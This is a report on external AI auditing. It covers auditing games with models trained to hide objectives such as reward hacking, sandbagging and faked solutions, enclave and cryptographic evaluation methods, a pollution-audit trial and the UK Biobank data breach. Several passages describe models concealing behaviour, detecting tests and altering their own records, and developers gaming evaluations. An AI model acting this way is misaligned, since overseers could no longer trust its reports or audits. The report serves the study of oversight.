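In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The model had been trained to conceal that it was reward hacking, which means seeking high scores from the system that grades a model during training, whether or not its answers are good. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the model's weights and training data led teams to the objective, while the team with only API access failed to find it.

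This result supports the view that black-box access is insufficient, but the evidence is limited. The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game does not show which of them mattered. And since only one team was limited to an API, it may have lost because it was less skilled or less lucky. A second game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, also supports this view. In that game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability.

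People cannot replay such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent based on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 target models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

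With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. In that tool, a helper model wrote many different openings, and the target model continued them as raw text outside the usual chat format. The next two best tools were also black-box tools that used a helper model.

White-box tools helped much less. On average, they raised success from about 40% to 47% on the targets that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 or 4 percentage points on those with the strongest training against confession. One tool, which altered activations to make a target more honest, cut the agent's overall success to 22%, partly because the targets confessed to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases, a tool produced a good clue but the agent failed to interpret it. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for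 the difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent manages to do with it.

These findings conflict less with the earlier games than they seem to. The agent's tools did not include the training data, which the winners had in the game by Marks and colleagues. The most successful black-box tools require an API that lets the auditor bypass the normal chat format, so an auditor restricted to a public chatbot could not use them. A stronger agent or a skilled person might also make better use of the white-box clues. The experiment does show that a developer can grant deep access without making the audit much better if the auditor lacks the time or skill to use it.

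The hardest targets had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then been penalised for confessing. The agent caught them in about 22% of runs on average, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points. Real faults could be even harder to catch, because Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour through a narrow course of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually. Their main results also all come from variants of one model, Llama 70B.

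### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The auditors in all these experiments wanted to find the fault, but real auditors may have reasons not to. The best experiment on this problem comes from pollution control.

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that may pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Private auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure what it discharges, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors need relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, cannot audit the same plant more than three years running, and can lose their certificate for a false report. But the plants chose and paid their own auditors. They typically paid about 24,000 rupees, less than a proper audit cost at most plants, so some auditors probably took no measurements.

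Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to new rules with four parts:

- Random assignment: the researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
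- Central payment: a common fund paid auditors a fixed fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit.
- Back-checks: independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' visits, without warning, and took the same readings in the same places.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors put 73% of readings just below the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% there, according to a fuller report for a research funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). An earlier draft, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and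 the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012), adds that auditors lied most about the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at plants randomly assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the dishonesty, since the auditors' skill and character were the same at both kinds of plant.

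In response, the plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cuts at the dirtiest plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% fall. It also reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software that prevents auditors and officials from influencing who audits whom.

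Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. They have some evidence that pay for accuracy helped by itself, but it comes from comparing the two years rather than from random assignment. The package's success in Gujarat may not carry over to a system that adopts only part of it, such as an industry fund that pays evaluators but lets companies keep choosing them.

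The researchers also more than doubled the number of government inspections at another randomly chosen group of plants. In a preliminary analysis, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator cited these plants for more violations but did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, and pollution did not fall significantly. The estimated reduction was about half that from better audits, so inspections may have helped a little. The regulator also enforced the audit requirement inconsistently. Between a quarter and just over a third of plants submitted no audit each year, and many of them went unpunished.

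### How far the trial applies to AI evaluators

An AI developer that chooses or pays its own evaluator creates the same conflict of interest. Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could stay with one plant, required qualifications and threatened to remove certificates, yet close to a third of readings were still false. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators who work inside AI companies, but this is unlikely to be enough if the company still chooses the next evaluator.

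AI audits probably wouldn't involve as much dishonesty as the Gujarat audits did. Gujarat's auditors were private firms competing on price, and some audits sold for less than the required work would cost. Several leading AI evaluators are non-profits whose influence depends on their reputation. Duflo and colleagues suspected that misreporting was less severe among the large, mostly non-profit institutions that audited another class of plant in Gujarat, although they had no data on them. They also caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

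Bias in AI evaluation would probably also take a different form. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back can agree to a narrow scope, leave out a promising line of attack or describe a bad result mildly, all without falsifying any figures. Repeating the same measurements would not reveal this, so a back-check would need a second team to examine the same system from the start and look for what the first team missed.

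A back-check also needs a true value to compare with. Engineers in Gujarat could take another sample within days, but nobody has an instrument that measures whether a model would sabotage its developer. Duflo and colleagues discuss a theoretical scheme in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports it. They thought the equivalent in Gujarat, encouraging plants to pollute more, would be impractical. Planting a fault in an AI model, as in the auditing games, is fairly easy. A regulator could occasionally give evaluators a model with a planted fault, without telling them which model it was, and publish how often they found the fault.

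Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and more willing auditors than the trial needed, but there are only a handful of frontier developers and few teams able to assess them. An outside body could still choose and pay the evaluator so that the developer couldn't shop around, though sometimes only one team would have the right skills.

The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to voluntary evaluations. Plants cleaned up because accurate reports would now reach a regulator that could close them or cut off their electricity. There may be no regulator with similar power to act on an honest report about an AI model. The pollution auditors could also collect their own samples at the pipe. Most AI evaluators receive whatever the developer's servers send them, so even an evaluator with no financial tie to the developer can, in good faith, report no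 problems based on answers the developer has chosen.

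## Technical trials of hardware enclaves for auditing

An auditor who tests a model through the developer's servers also has to trust the developer with the test questions, which could end up in the next model's training data, even by accident. Contracts usually forbid the developer from keeping the questions, but the auditor can't easily check whether the developer complies. The auditor could ask for a copy of the model's weights instead, but the weights are the developer's most valuable secret, and developers rarely share them.

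*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. A hardware enclave could protect both the evaluator and the developer, because the test runs on a machine whose contents neither can read.

### How a test runs in an enclave

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor, and the processor derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. Someone who copies that memory, even with physical access to the machine, gets only encrypted data.

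Encryption is no help if the software inside the enclave sends the data out again, so both sides need to know what that software is. As each layer loads, the hardware computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the code. The chip then signs the hashes, and this signed statement is the remote attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test in seven steps:

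1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor gathers the questions and the code that marks the answers.
2. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both sides request a remote attestation and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can upload a fake version of its material for the other to practise on.
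5. Each side uploads its real material through an encrypted channel.
6. Each side reads the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed should have it.

The sixth step is difficult because the code may also contain trade secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues let each side redact parts of its code, as long as a program confirms that the redacted parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

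This keeps hidden code from leaking the questions, but it doesn't prevent the code from falsifying the results. A developer could use only approved functions to write a few hidden lines that detect questions about weapons and replace the model's answers with refusals. So the auditor should insist on reading the code that handles questions and answers, even if the calculations in between stay hidden.

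### What a signed result proves

Suppose a developer says that its model refuses at least 98% of requests for help with chemical weapons. An auditor has written 500 such requests and kept them secret. After the two sides approve each other's code, the enclave runs the test, and the model refuses 495 requests, or 99%. The enclave releases that figure with hashes of the weights, the requests and the marking code, all signed by the chip.

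The signature proves that this code ran on these inputs and produced the 99% score. Afterwards, neither side can change the score or pretend that the test used different questions or weights.

A hash identifies the uploaded file but doesn't prove that customers get the same model. The developer may have uploaded a more cautious version than the one it sells.

If the auditor also has the enclave search the developer's incident log for chemical weapons cases and it finds two, the signature proves only that the file the developer uploaded contained two. The signature would still be valid if someone had deleted forty other cases before the upload, or if a misbehaving model had altered its own records.

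The signature also doesn't show that the test is any good. The 500 requests may all be blunt, while real attackers disguise theirs. The marking code may count any answer that begins with an apology as a refusal, even if a recipe follows. The model may also detect that it is being tested, since the enclave hides the questions from the developer but not from the model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research calls it "very difficult" to make sure that results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test.

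### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for sharing sensitive data, ran a first trial in 2024 with Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes it as the first time two organisations had tested AI evaluation in practice in the enclave of Nvidia's H100 chip.

The trial used GPT-2, an open model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret models and tested it on only five rows from a public set of biology questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even though everyone who had to approve it was on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class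 AI model* acknowledges that this trial did not reach the main goal of having two organisations protect actual secrets from each other.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a second trial in August 2026, in which Google put one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave for outsiders to test. AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. The Singapore AI Safety Institute brought its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The model ran on a single H100 GPU in Google's cloud.

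The pilot was less secure than its design, and each compromise meant that the testers had to trust Google more. The team decided that rebuilding the model from open-source parts would take too much work, so the testers could not inspect all the code, which AVERI knew and accepted. The surest way to learn what software a hash represents is to build an identical copy from the published source, but outsiders could not do this for the enclave's operating system. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

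The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to conspire to cheat, and have little reason to. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer being tested. Using a rival's cloud would separate those two roles, if Google were willing to send its weights there.

Trask, Messing and colleagues report no scores for Gemini, so the pilot provides evidence about the procedure but not about the model's safety. It also shows that a large developer will put a commercial model through such a test. They say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, as the 28-minute call in 2024 had suggested. The next technical step is to run models too large for one chip, which need a cluster of enclaves. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could reveal details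 of the model.

### Tying the test to the model people use

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for users to check that they are talking to the model the auditor tested. After the test, the enclave posts the hashes and the score to a public log. The developer then serves the model to customers from enclaves too, each of which compares the hash of its weights with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Every answer comes with a signature that links it to the model and its audit score.

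They built a prototype using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. Their Amazon enclave had no graphics chip, so it was slow and expensive:

| Set-up | Tokens (word pieces) per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, ordinary processor | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, graphics chip | 202 | $0.12 |

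The enclave itself only about doubled the cost, and most of the remaining difference came from running without a graphics chip. The team also had to compress the model to make it fit. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the graphics chip, although the uncompressed model could take in more text at once. An enclave can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but the two may behave differently, so an auditor would still have to show that the result applies to the original.

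Enclaves on graphics chips lose much less speed. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found a slowdown of less than 7% for most queries on the H100's generation of chips. Results for Nvidia's next generation conflict. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of a few percent on the B200 when they configured the software correctly. A paper on the website of Phala, which sells enclave services, reports losses on the later B300 of 13–22% for one common type of model and up to 25% for another.

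Even a 25% loss would be tolerable for a one-day audit, but the scheme requires the developer to serve every customer from an enclave, which would make the same loss a large, permanent expense.

Developers may have reasons besides auditing to pay for hardware enclaves. Anthropic is researching servers that can read users' data only after being verified as trustworthy, partly to protect its model weights from theft. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes new security hardware that could verify which model a test ran on and that the developer ran certain tests at regular intervals during training. Neither would let an auditor see what a developer's staff run internally on machines without this protection.

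### Looking inside the model

In the Google pilot, the testers had only black-box access. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, wants to use enclaves for deeper access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, consider such access necessary for finding hidden risks. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a design of this kind. The weights stay in the enclave, and the evaluator uses a standard interface to request signals from inside the model without seeing the weights. A controlled exit limits what the evaluator can take away.

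Pour Demain tried part of this on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight Nvidia H200 chips. The evaluators' tool copied out the model's activations as the model ran. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave's protection slowed GLM-5.1 by about 7% in normal use and 33% with the tool attached. The machine has to encrypt whatever passes between its main processor and its graphics chips, and the tool makes them exchange messages far more often. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclaves, think better software could recover some of the lost speed.

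Deep access to a very large model is feasible inside an enclave, at least when the weights are public and nobody is trying to steal them. Deciding what evaluators can take out is harder. Letting them export activations for any number of inputs may allow them to reconstruct parts of the model, but limiting them to a final score forces them to plan the whole analysis beforehand. Secure research environments check outputs for the same reason, and UK Biobank lacked such a check. The design's interface for evaluators still needs to be built and tested.

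### An auditor in a box

A 2026 proposal called "auditor in a box" would use enclaves to examine a company's records. Some questions are too loosely defined for an ordinary program to answer. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a developer is training a model on its own written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide its thinking. The evidence might be scattered across code, training settings and staff messages.

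Under the proposal, an open language model reads this material inside the enclave. The two sides first sign a plan that specifies the records, the exact prompts and the form of the answer. If the model gives one yes-or-no answer a week, at most 52 bits of information leave the company in a year, no matter how much the model reads.

Both sides can inspect an open model, but a developer with something to hide could also test thousands of documents on its own copy until it found one that made the model answer "no", and then plant that document in the records. The model will also raise false alarms, which the developer can appeal by sending more evidence into the enclave. A public log records each attempt, so a long run of failed appeals would look suspicious.

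A developer could also leave documents out. To guard against this, an evaluator with wide access to the company would decide which questions to ask, connect the enclave to the company's live systems, and return periodically to check that the connection still works. The enclave could therefore supplement an embedded assessment but not replace one. A working demonstration runs example plans in a real enclave but does not audit a real developer's records.

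### Proofs that need no enclave

Anyone who relies on an enclave's signature has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require this trust, because the auditor can check them with mathematics alone.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to model tests. The developer first sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the test texts. The developer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights produced the reported score, such as the probability the model assigns to a refusal after a dangerous request. The developer cannot train the model for the test because the weights are fixed before it sees the texts. But it does see them eventually, so the auditor needs new texts for the next model.

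Such proofs used to be extremely slow, and some still are. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a 16-token run of the largest GPT-2 model it tested took almost nine minutes on an ordinary processor. An earlier system took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). That paper's own method takes milliseconds, but it relies on an assumption about neural networks instead of a cryptographic guarantee.

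Liang and colleagues report that proving the result for one 512-token text on a graphics chip takes 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. A developer could prove the results of 1,000 test texts on the largest model in about 36 hours. The auditor can check each proof in under half a second. The commitment is made only once and takes a little over two minutes per billion parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters would need about a day and a half if the trend continues that far.

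These figures are optimistic, since Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the results. Long texts are a bigger problem. The slowest part of the proof involves comparing every token with every other, so it takes about a hundred times as much computation for a text ten times as long. Short tests of modest models may now be feasible, but an AI agent that works for hours produces far too much text. Even with a perfect proof, the auditor would still not know whether the committed weights are the ones customers use.

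### Attacks on enclaves

Researchers have broken enclaves in several ways. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects of a calculation, such as its timing. Others disturb the chip to cause errors, or give it false information about where data sits in memory. If a chip's signing key leaked, whoever obtained it could forge attestations. Many attacks require control of the machine, which may belong to the company being audited.

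Ordinary software mistakes can also make enclaves less secure. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a review of the enclaves that let WhatsApp users have AI summarise their private messages. The review found 28 problems, eight of which might have let attackers get around the privacy protection. Meta fixed problems that the review found, but a system that a few people assemble for a single audit probably won't be inspected as thoroughly.

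Chip manufacturers respond to attacks by updating the low-level software on their chips. The attestation includes the software's version, so an auditor can refuse a chip that is out of date. The two sides can also run the same test on enclaves from different manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that an attacker would then have to break all of the enclaves to fake the result, but only one to steal the secrets. That seems acceptable when testing an open model, but not when the test involves weights that cost billions of dollars to produce.

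### What is left for the contract

With a working enclave, the auditor does not have to trust the developer to delete the questions, and the developer does not have to trust the auditor not to copy the weights. Either side would have to break the enclave to violate these terms, so it matters less that the other side would probably never find out. An enclave also prevents the selective answering that Goyal and colleagues simulated, as long as the auditor has read the code that handles the replies.

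The contract still has to require the developer to take part, submit its riskiest model and act on the result. It also has to address how a developer might respond to a test that is going badly. A developer that hosts the enclave can switch it off during the test, and if only the developer receives the score, it can withhold a bad one. The two sides could approve code that announces each test in a public log when it starts and posts the score when it ends. An announcement without a score would then prompt questions, but the developer has to agree to this logging in advance.

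Enclaves also work best for questions an auditor can write down beforehand. Exploration like that done by METR's evaluator at Anthropic would be very slow if two organisations had to read and approve new code before every step.

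## Breaches of agreement in health research data schemes

Most schemes that share sensitive data rely on contracts, and health research has used them on a large scale. UK Biobank, a British charity, has given tens of thousands of researchers access to its health data on standard terms. In April 2026, it learned that people were offering volunteers' records for sale on a Chinese shopping site. In June, it published its Oversight Committee's report, which gives an unusually detailed account of how a data use agreement failed (UK Biobank, 2026).

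### Downloads under contract

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and opened the data to researchers in 2012. A researcher's institution signed a three-year contract, the Material Transfer Agreement, and downloaded a copy of the data. It promised to keep the copy secure, share it with nobody outside the project and delete it at the end. Before release, UK Biobank replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code number for each volunteer.

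UK Biobank gave early projects only the data they needed for a stated question. From about 2016, it also released broad datasets for exploratory work, so a leaked copy could reveal much more about each person. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had downloaded data.

UK Biobank monitored these projects mainly through paperwork. Every year, each institution declared that it was following the agreement and that everyone with access was registered. Staff also compared published papers with the approved proposal and the list of registered researchers. This check can catch a team that publishes on an unapproved subject, but not someone who passes the data to an outsider and publishes nothing. The agreement gave UK Biobank the right to audit recipients, but the routine monitoring the committee describes does not include audits.

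By 2026, about 700 institutions whose agreements with UK Biobank had expired had not confirmed that they had deleted the data. The committee also counts about 1,500 institutions that could download data before the rules changed in 2024, but does not say whether they include the 700. If they do, nearly half of the 1,500 had not confirmed deletion. Many may have deleted their copies and ignored the reminders, but UK Biobank cannot tell which ones did. It can suspend institutions that fail to report, but suspension has little effect on those that have finished their research.

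### A platform without an output check

Genome sequences were too large for most researchers to download, so in 2020 UK Biobank began building the Research Analysis Platform, a secure research environment on servers in the UK. It opened to all researchers in September 2021. Genome sequences stayed on the platform, but researchers could still download most other data.

In mid-2024, UK Biobank made the platform the default. New projects had to use it, while about 3,000 existing projects could keep their copies of the data until their agreements ran out. Some institutions received exemptions, partly because the platform lacked tools for analysing medical images.

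The new block on downloads applied only to the files that UK Biobank supplied. Researchers still needed to take out tables and graphs for their papers, so the platform let them download files they had made themselves. If a researcher opened a table of diagnoses, deleted one column and saved the rest under a new name, the platform would treat the new file as a result, even if it contained the records of half a million people. The only safeguards against this were a rule in the contract and instruction in a training course.

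An output check would have closed this gap, and UK Biobank knew it needed one. In 2025, it agreed with NHS England and the government that family doctors' records would not go on the platform until a check was in place. The following February, it published a tender notice, *“Airlock” Output Checking System* (2026), inviting companies to build part of the check. UK Biobank had estimated that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it decided to wait for an automated system. But it could have added cruder protection sooner. Within days of learning about the sale listings, it announced a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring of exports, as Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026) reported.

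In March 2026, before the listings appeared, the campaign group medConfidential pointed out in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that the platform seemed to have no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes. UK Biobank claimed to follow that framework, but under "safe outputs" it cited its review of researchers' publications, which takes place after the data have left the platform.

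### Records on code-sharing sites

Many scientific journals ask researchers to publish the code behind their results. Some researchers who uploaded their code to GitHub, a code-sharing site, also uploaded participants' records. UK Biobank first found such a case in 2022. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026), a *Guardian* investigation in March 2026 found dozens of cases. One file held millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 people.

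UK Biobank gets these files removed by sending GitHub legal notices based on copyright law. The committee does not give a total, so the public counts come from outsiders:

- Rocher and Morley, in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, an editorial in the medical journal *BMJ* in April 2026, put the number at 80 or more, based on the *Guardian*'s reporting in March.
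- By 23 April, Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, had tracked 110 notices aimed at 197 code repositories belonging to 170 developers. The figures come from a forum post by Cynddl, in *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, Rocher's account there.

More than 22,000 researchers have used the data. If all 170 developers were among them, the notices would have targeted about 0.8% of them. The share of researchers who exposed data could be higher, because this count includes only files that UK Biobank found on one site. A notice can't retrieve copies that other people made before the file was removed.

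The *Guardian* also tested whether someone could identify a particular person in the leaked data. A volunteer gave a reporter their month and year of birth and some details of a major operation, which the reporter used to find the volunteer's hospital diagnoses.

A person's month of birth and the time of an operation can be enough to single them out. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, so its volunteers were born in roughly 360 months. A file on 400,000 of them would contain about 1,100 people for each month of birth. If one in a thousand of those people had a certain operation at a certain time, only about one person would match.

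The test involved one cooperative volunteer, so it cannot show how many people are at risk, but removing names and addresses did not make every record anonymous. A neighbour, employer or relative may well know when someone was born and when they had surgery.

Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, replied that there had been no evidence in 14 years of anyone identifying a participant against their will. The committee puts known cases at fewer than one in 500,000. But someone who looked up a colleague's diagnoses would have no reason to tell UK Biobank, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none occurred. The committee also complains of a lack of "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" about the risk.

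### The three sale listings

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank about a listing on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff searched the site and found more than 160 relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that anyone could download for free, but three appeared to offer participants' records.

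| Listing | Who exported the data | Whose account | Institutions banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project | A registered colleague's | Second Xiangya Hospital |
| Second | Not known | Not known | Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and China-Japan Union Hospital |
| Third | A temporary employee who was not registered on the project | A registered researcher's | Tongji Hospital |

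The first listing described tables that covered all 500,000 volunteers and included diagnosis codes. UK Biobank staff posed as a buyer and received screenshots, which they matched to a project at Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher then confirmed that the postgraduate had admitted taking the data.

In the second case, the listing offered code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of participants' code numbers. UK Biobank traced the numbers to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead researcher in Beijing contacted the seller, examined the dataset and reported that it was not the one the project had received. UK Biobank's analysts agreed and traced the dataset to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained why the seller had a screenshot from one project and a dataset from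 another. UK Biobank banned the two hospitals linked to the screenshot, but may reconsider when the investigation ends. It has written to the Shanghai hospital, and the committee mentions no ban there.

In the third case, a monitoring company working for UK Biobank obtained a sample of the data, which analysts traced to Tongji Hospital.

In the first and third cases, UK Biobank had vetted the owner of the account but not the person who used it. Stricter review of applications would not have helped, because the proposals were legitimate and did not name the people who exported the data. Two-factor login makes a stolen password less useful, but a researcher who lends an account can pass on the login code too.

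### An anonymous tip-off

UK Biobank already paid the monitoring company to search the internet and the dark web for its data. It also had automated tools for searching code-sharing sites, and the company that ran its platform could send alerts about unusual downloads. None of these alerted UK Biobank to the listings, even though the listings mentioned it. The independent risk expert who advised the committee concluded that without the email, UK Biobank might never have known.

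Once UK Biobank knew where to look, it found the other two listings and wrote to three institutions within three days. Its data labelling made this possible, because analysts could trace the code numbers in a screenshot to the project that had received them. An AI developer that shares chat logs could do the same by numbering the records differently for each research team. This would not prevent leaks, but researchers would know that a leaked copy might be traced to them.

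The labels help only once someone finds a copy, and these copies were easier to find because the sellers were advertising them. It would be much harder to notice a team that kept the data after its project ended or used it for a purpose the agreement didn't cover. The number of known breaches is therefore a minimum, and probably a poor guide to the total.

The next lead also came from an anonymous researcher, who reported on 25 April that MUMDATA, a Chinese company offering training in medical data analysis, was using participants' records without permission. UK Biobank could not conclusively match the sample dataset to a project, but it linked a screenshot in the company's training materials to Soochow University and demanded an explanation. UK Biobank appears to have relied heavily on voluntary reports from other researchers to detect misuse.

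### Penalties and repairs

UK Biobank banned the individuals it identified as well as the hospitals. It told Second Xiangya Hospital to close all its projects and delete the data, and began closing projects at Tongji. The committee mentions no fines or claims for compensation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Louise Thomas, who uses UK Biobank's images in research at the University of Westminster, asked what legal action would follow and suggested that the offenders pay for the new output check.

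The UK's data protection regulator is looking into whether a third party committed the crime of obtaining personal data without permission. The enquiry therefore leaves open the possibility that these records count as personal data even though they contain no names.

A ban is a serious penalty for a hospital with active projects, and thousands of researchers who had done nothing wrong also lost access temporarily. At the government's request, UK Biobank shut the whole platform on 23 April, stopped analyses that were running and emailed 28,582 researchers. Some wrote back about thesis deadlines and grant milestones.

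The committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted them all:

1. Bring serious incidents to a board committee within 24 hours. The full board heard about this one after a week.
2. Be able to contact every participant on the same day. Many learned of the listings from the news.
3. Commission an outside review of the security of UK Biobank's systems.
4. Review the access process from start to finish, including the use of tougher sanctions.
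5. Set up a security team to look for misuse.
6. Have downloaded copies deleted, and audit recipients according to risk.
7. Stop participants' records from leaving the platform, using a manual output check first and an automated one later.
8. Commission research into how easily someone could re-identify participants.
9. Reconsider how much risk the board is willing to accept.

Most of the recommendations concern what happens after a researcher has been approved. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, likewise uses the case to argue for shifting the emphasis to oversight that continues for as long as the data are in use. The eighth recommendation also covers AI. The committee warns that if researchers train a model on participants' records, someone might later prompt it to reproduce them. Output checks therefore have to cover trained models as well as tables.

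UK Biobank set up the new board committee at once. In *UKB-RAP*, a message to researchers, Collins (2026) announced a phased reopening from September. At first, researchers would be able to analyse data but not download results. A manual output check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. All projects would get six extra months.

Collins also required institutions to show, before they regain access, that they have deleted the data from finished projects and completed their training and annual reports. This is probably UK Biobank's strongest means of enforcement so far, because researchers badly want access. It works less well on institutions that don't plan to use the data again. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reports that some researchers remain barred because they left participants'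 records in private code repositories.

The platform had not reopened by the end of September. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* explains that the timing depends partly on approval from the public bodies that supply health records. On 22 October, Collins wrote that an independent security firm had found that the platform met its requirements, but that those approvals were still outstanding. The Chinese news outlet Caixin reported on 13 November that they had still not been given, in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, refers to a "staged reopening" but does not make clear whether anyone has regained access. As of early December, reopening seems close, but there is no firm evidence that it has happened.

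The output check will need its own test. UK Biobank could have someone disguise a few participants' records as ordinary results, try to export them, and count how many get through.

### Who investigated

The Oversight Committee had five members, all of whom already had roles at UK Biobank. Bernard Taylor, the chair, also led its audit and risk committee and its information governance committee. Michael Ferguson chaired the committee that reviews applications for data, and Nicola Perrin chaired the one that advises on ethics. The other two, Anthony Finkelstein and Adrian Smith, were external members of the information governance committee.

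The committee's secretary was Jonathan Sellors, UK Biobank's general counsel and data protection officer. Sellors had helped respond to the listings and was one of the seven executives the committee interviewed. In a single day, Taylor and Ferguson interviewed all seven executives and two participants whom UK Biobank's staff had selected.

The committee also hired an independent risk expert, whom it does not name. UK Biobank counts this expert as part of the committee in a Q&A page, but the report lists the expert only as an adviser.

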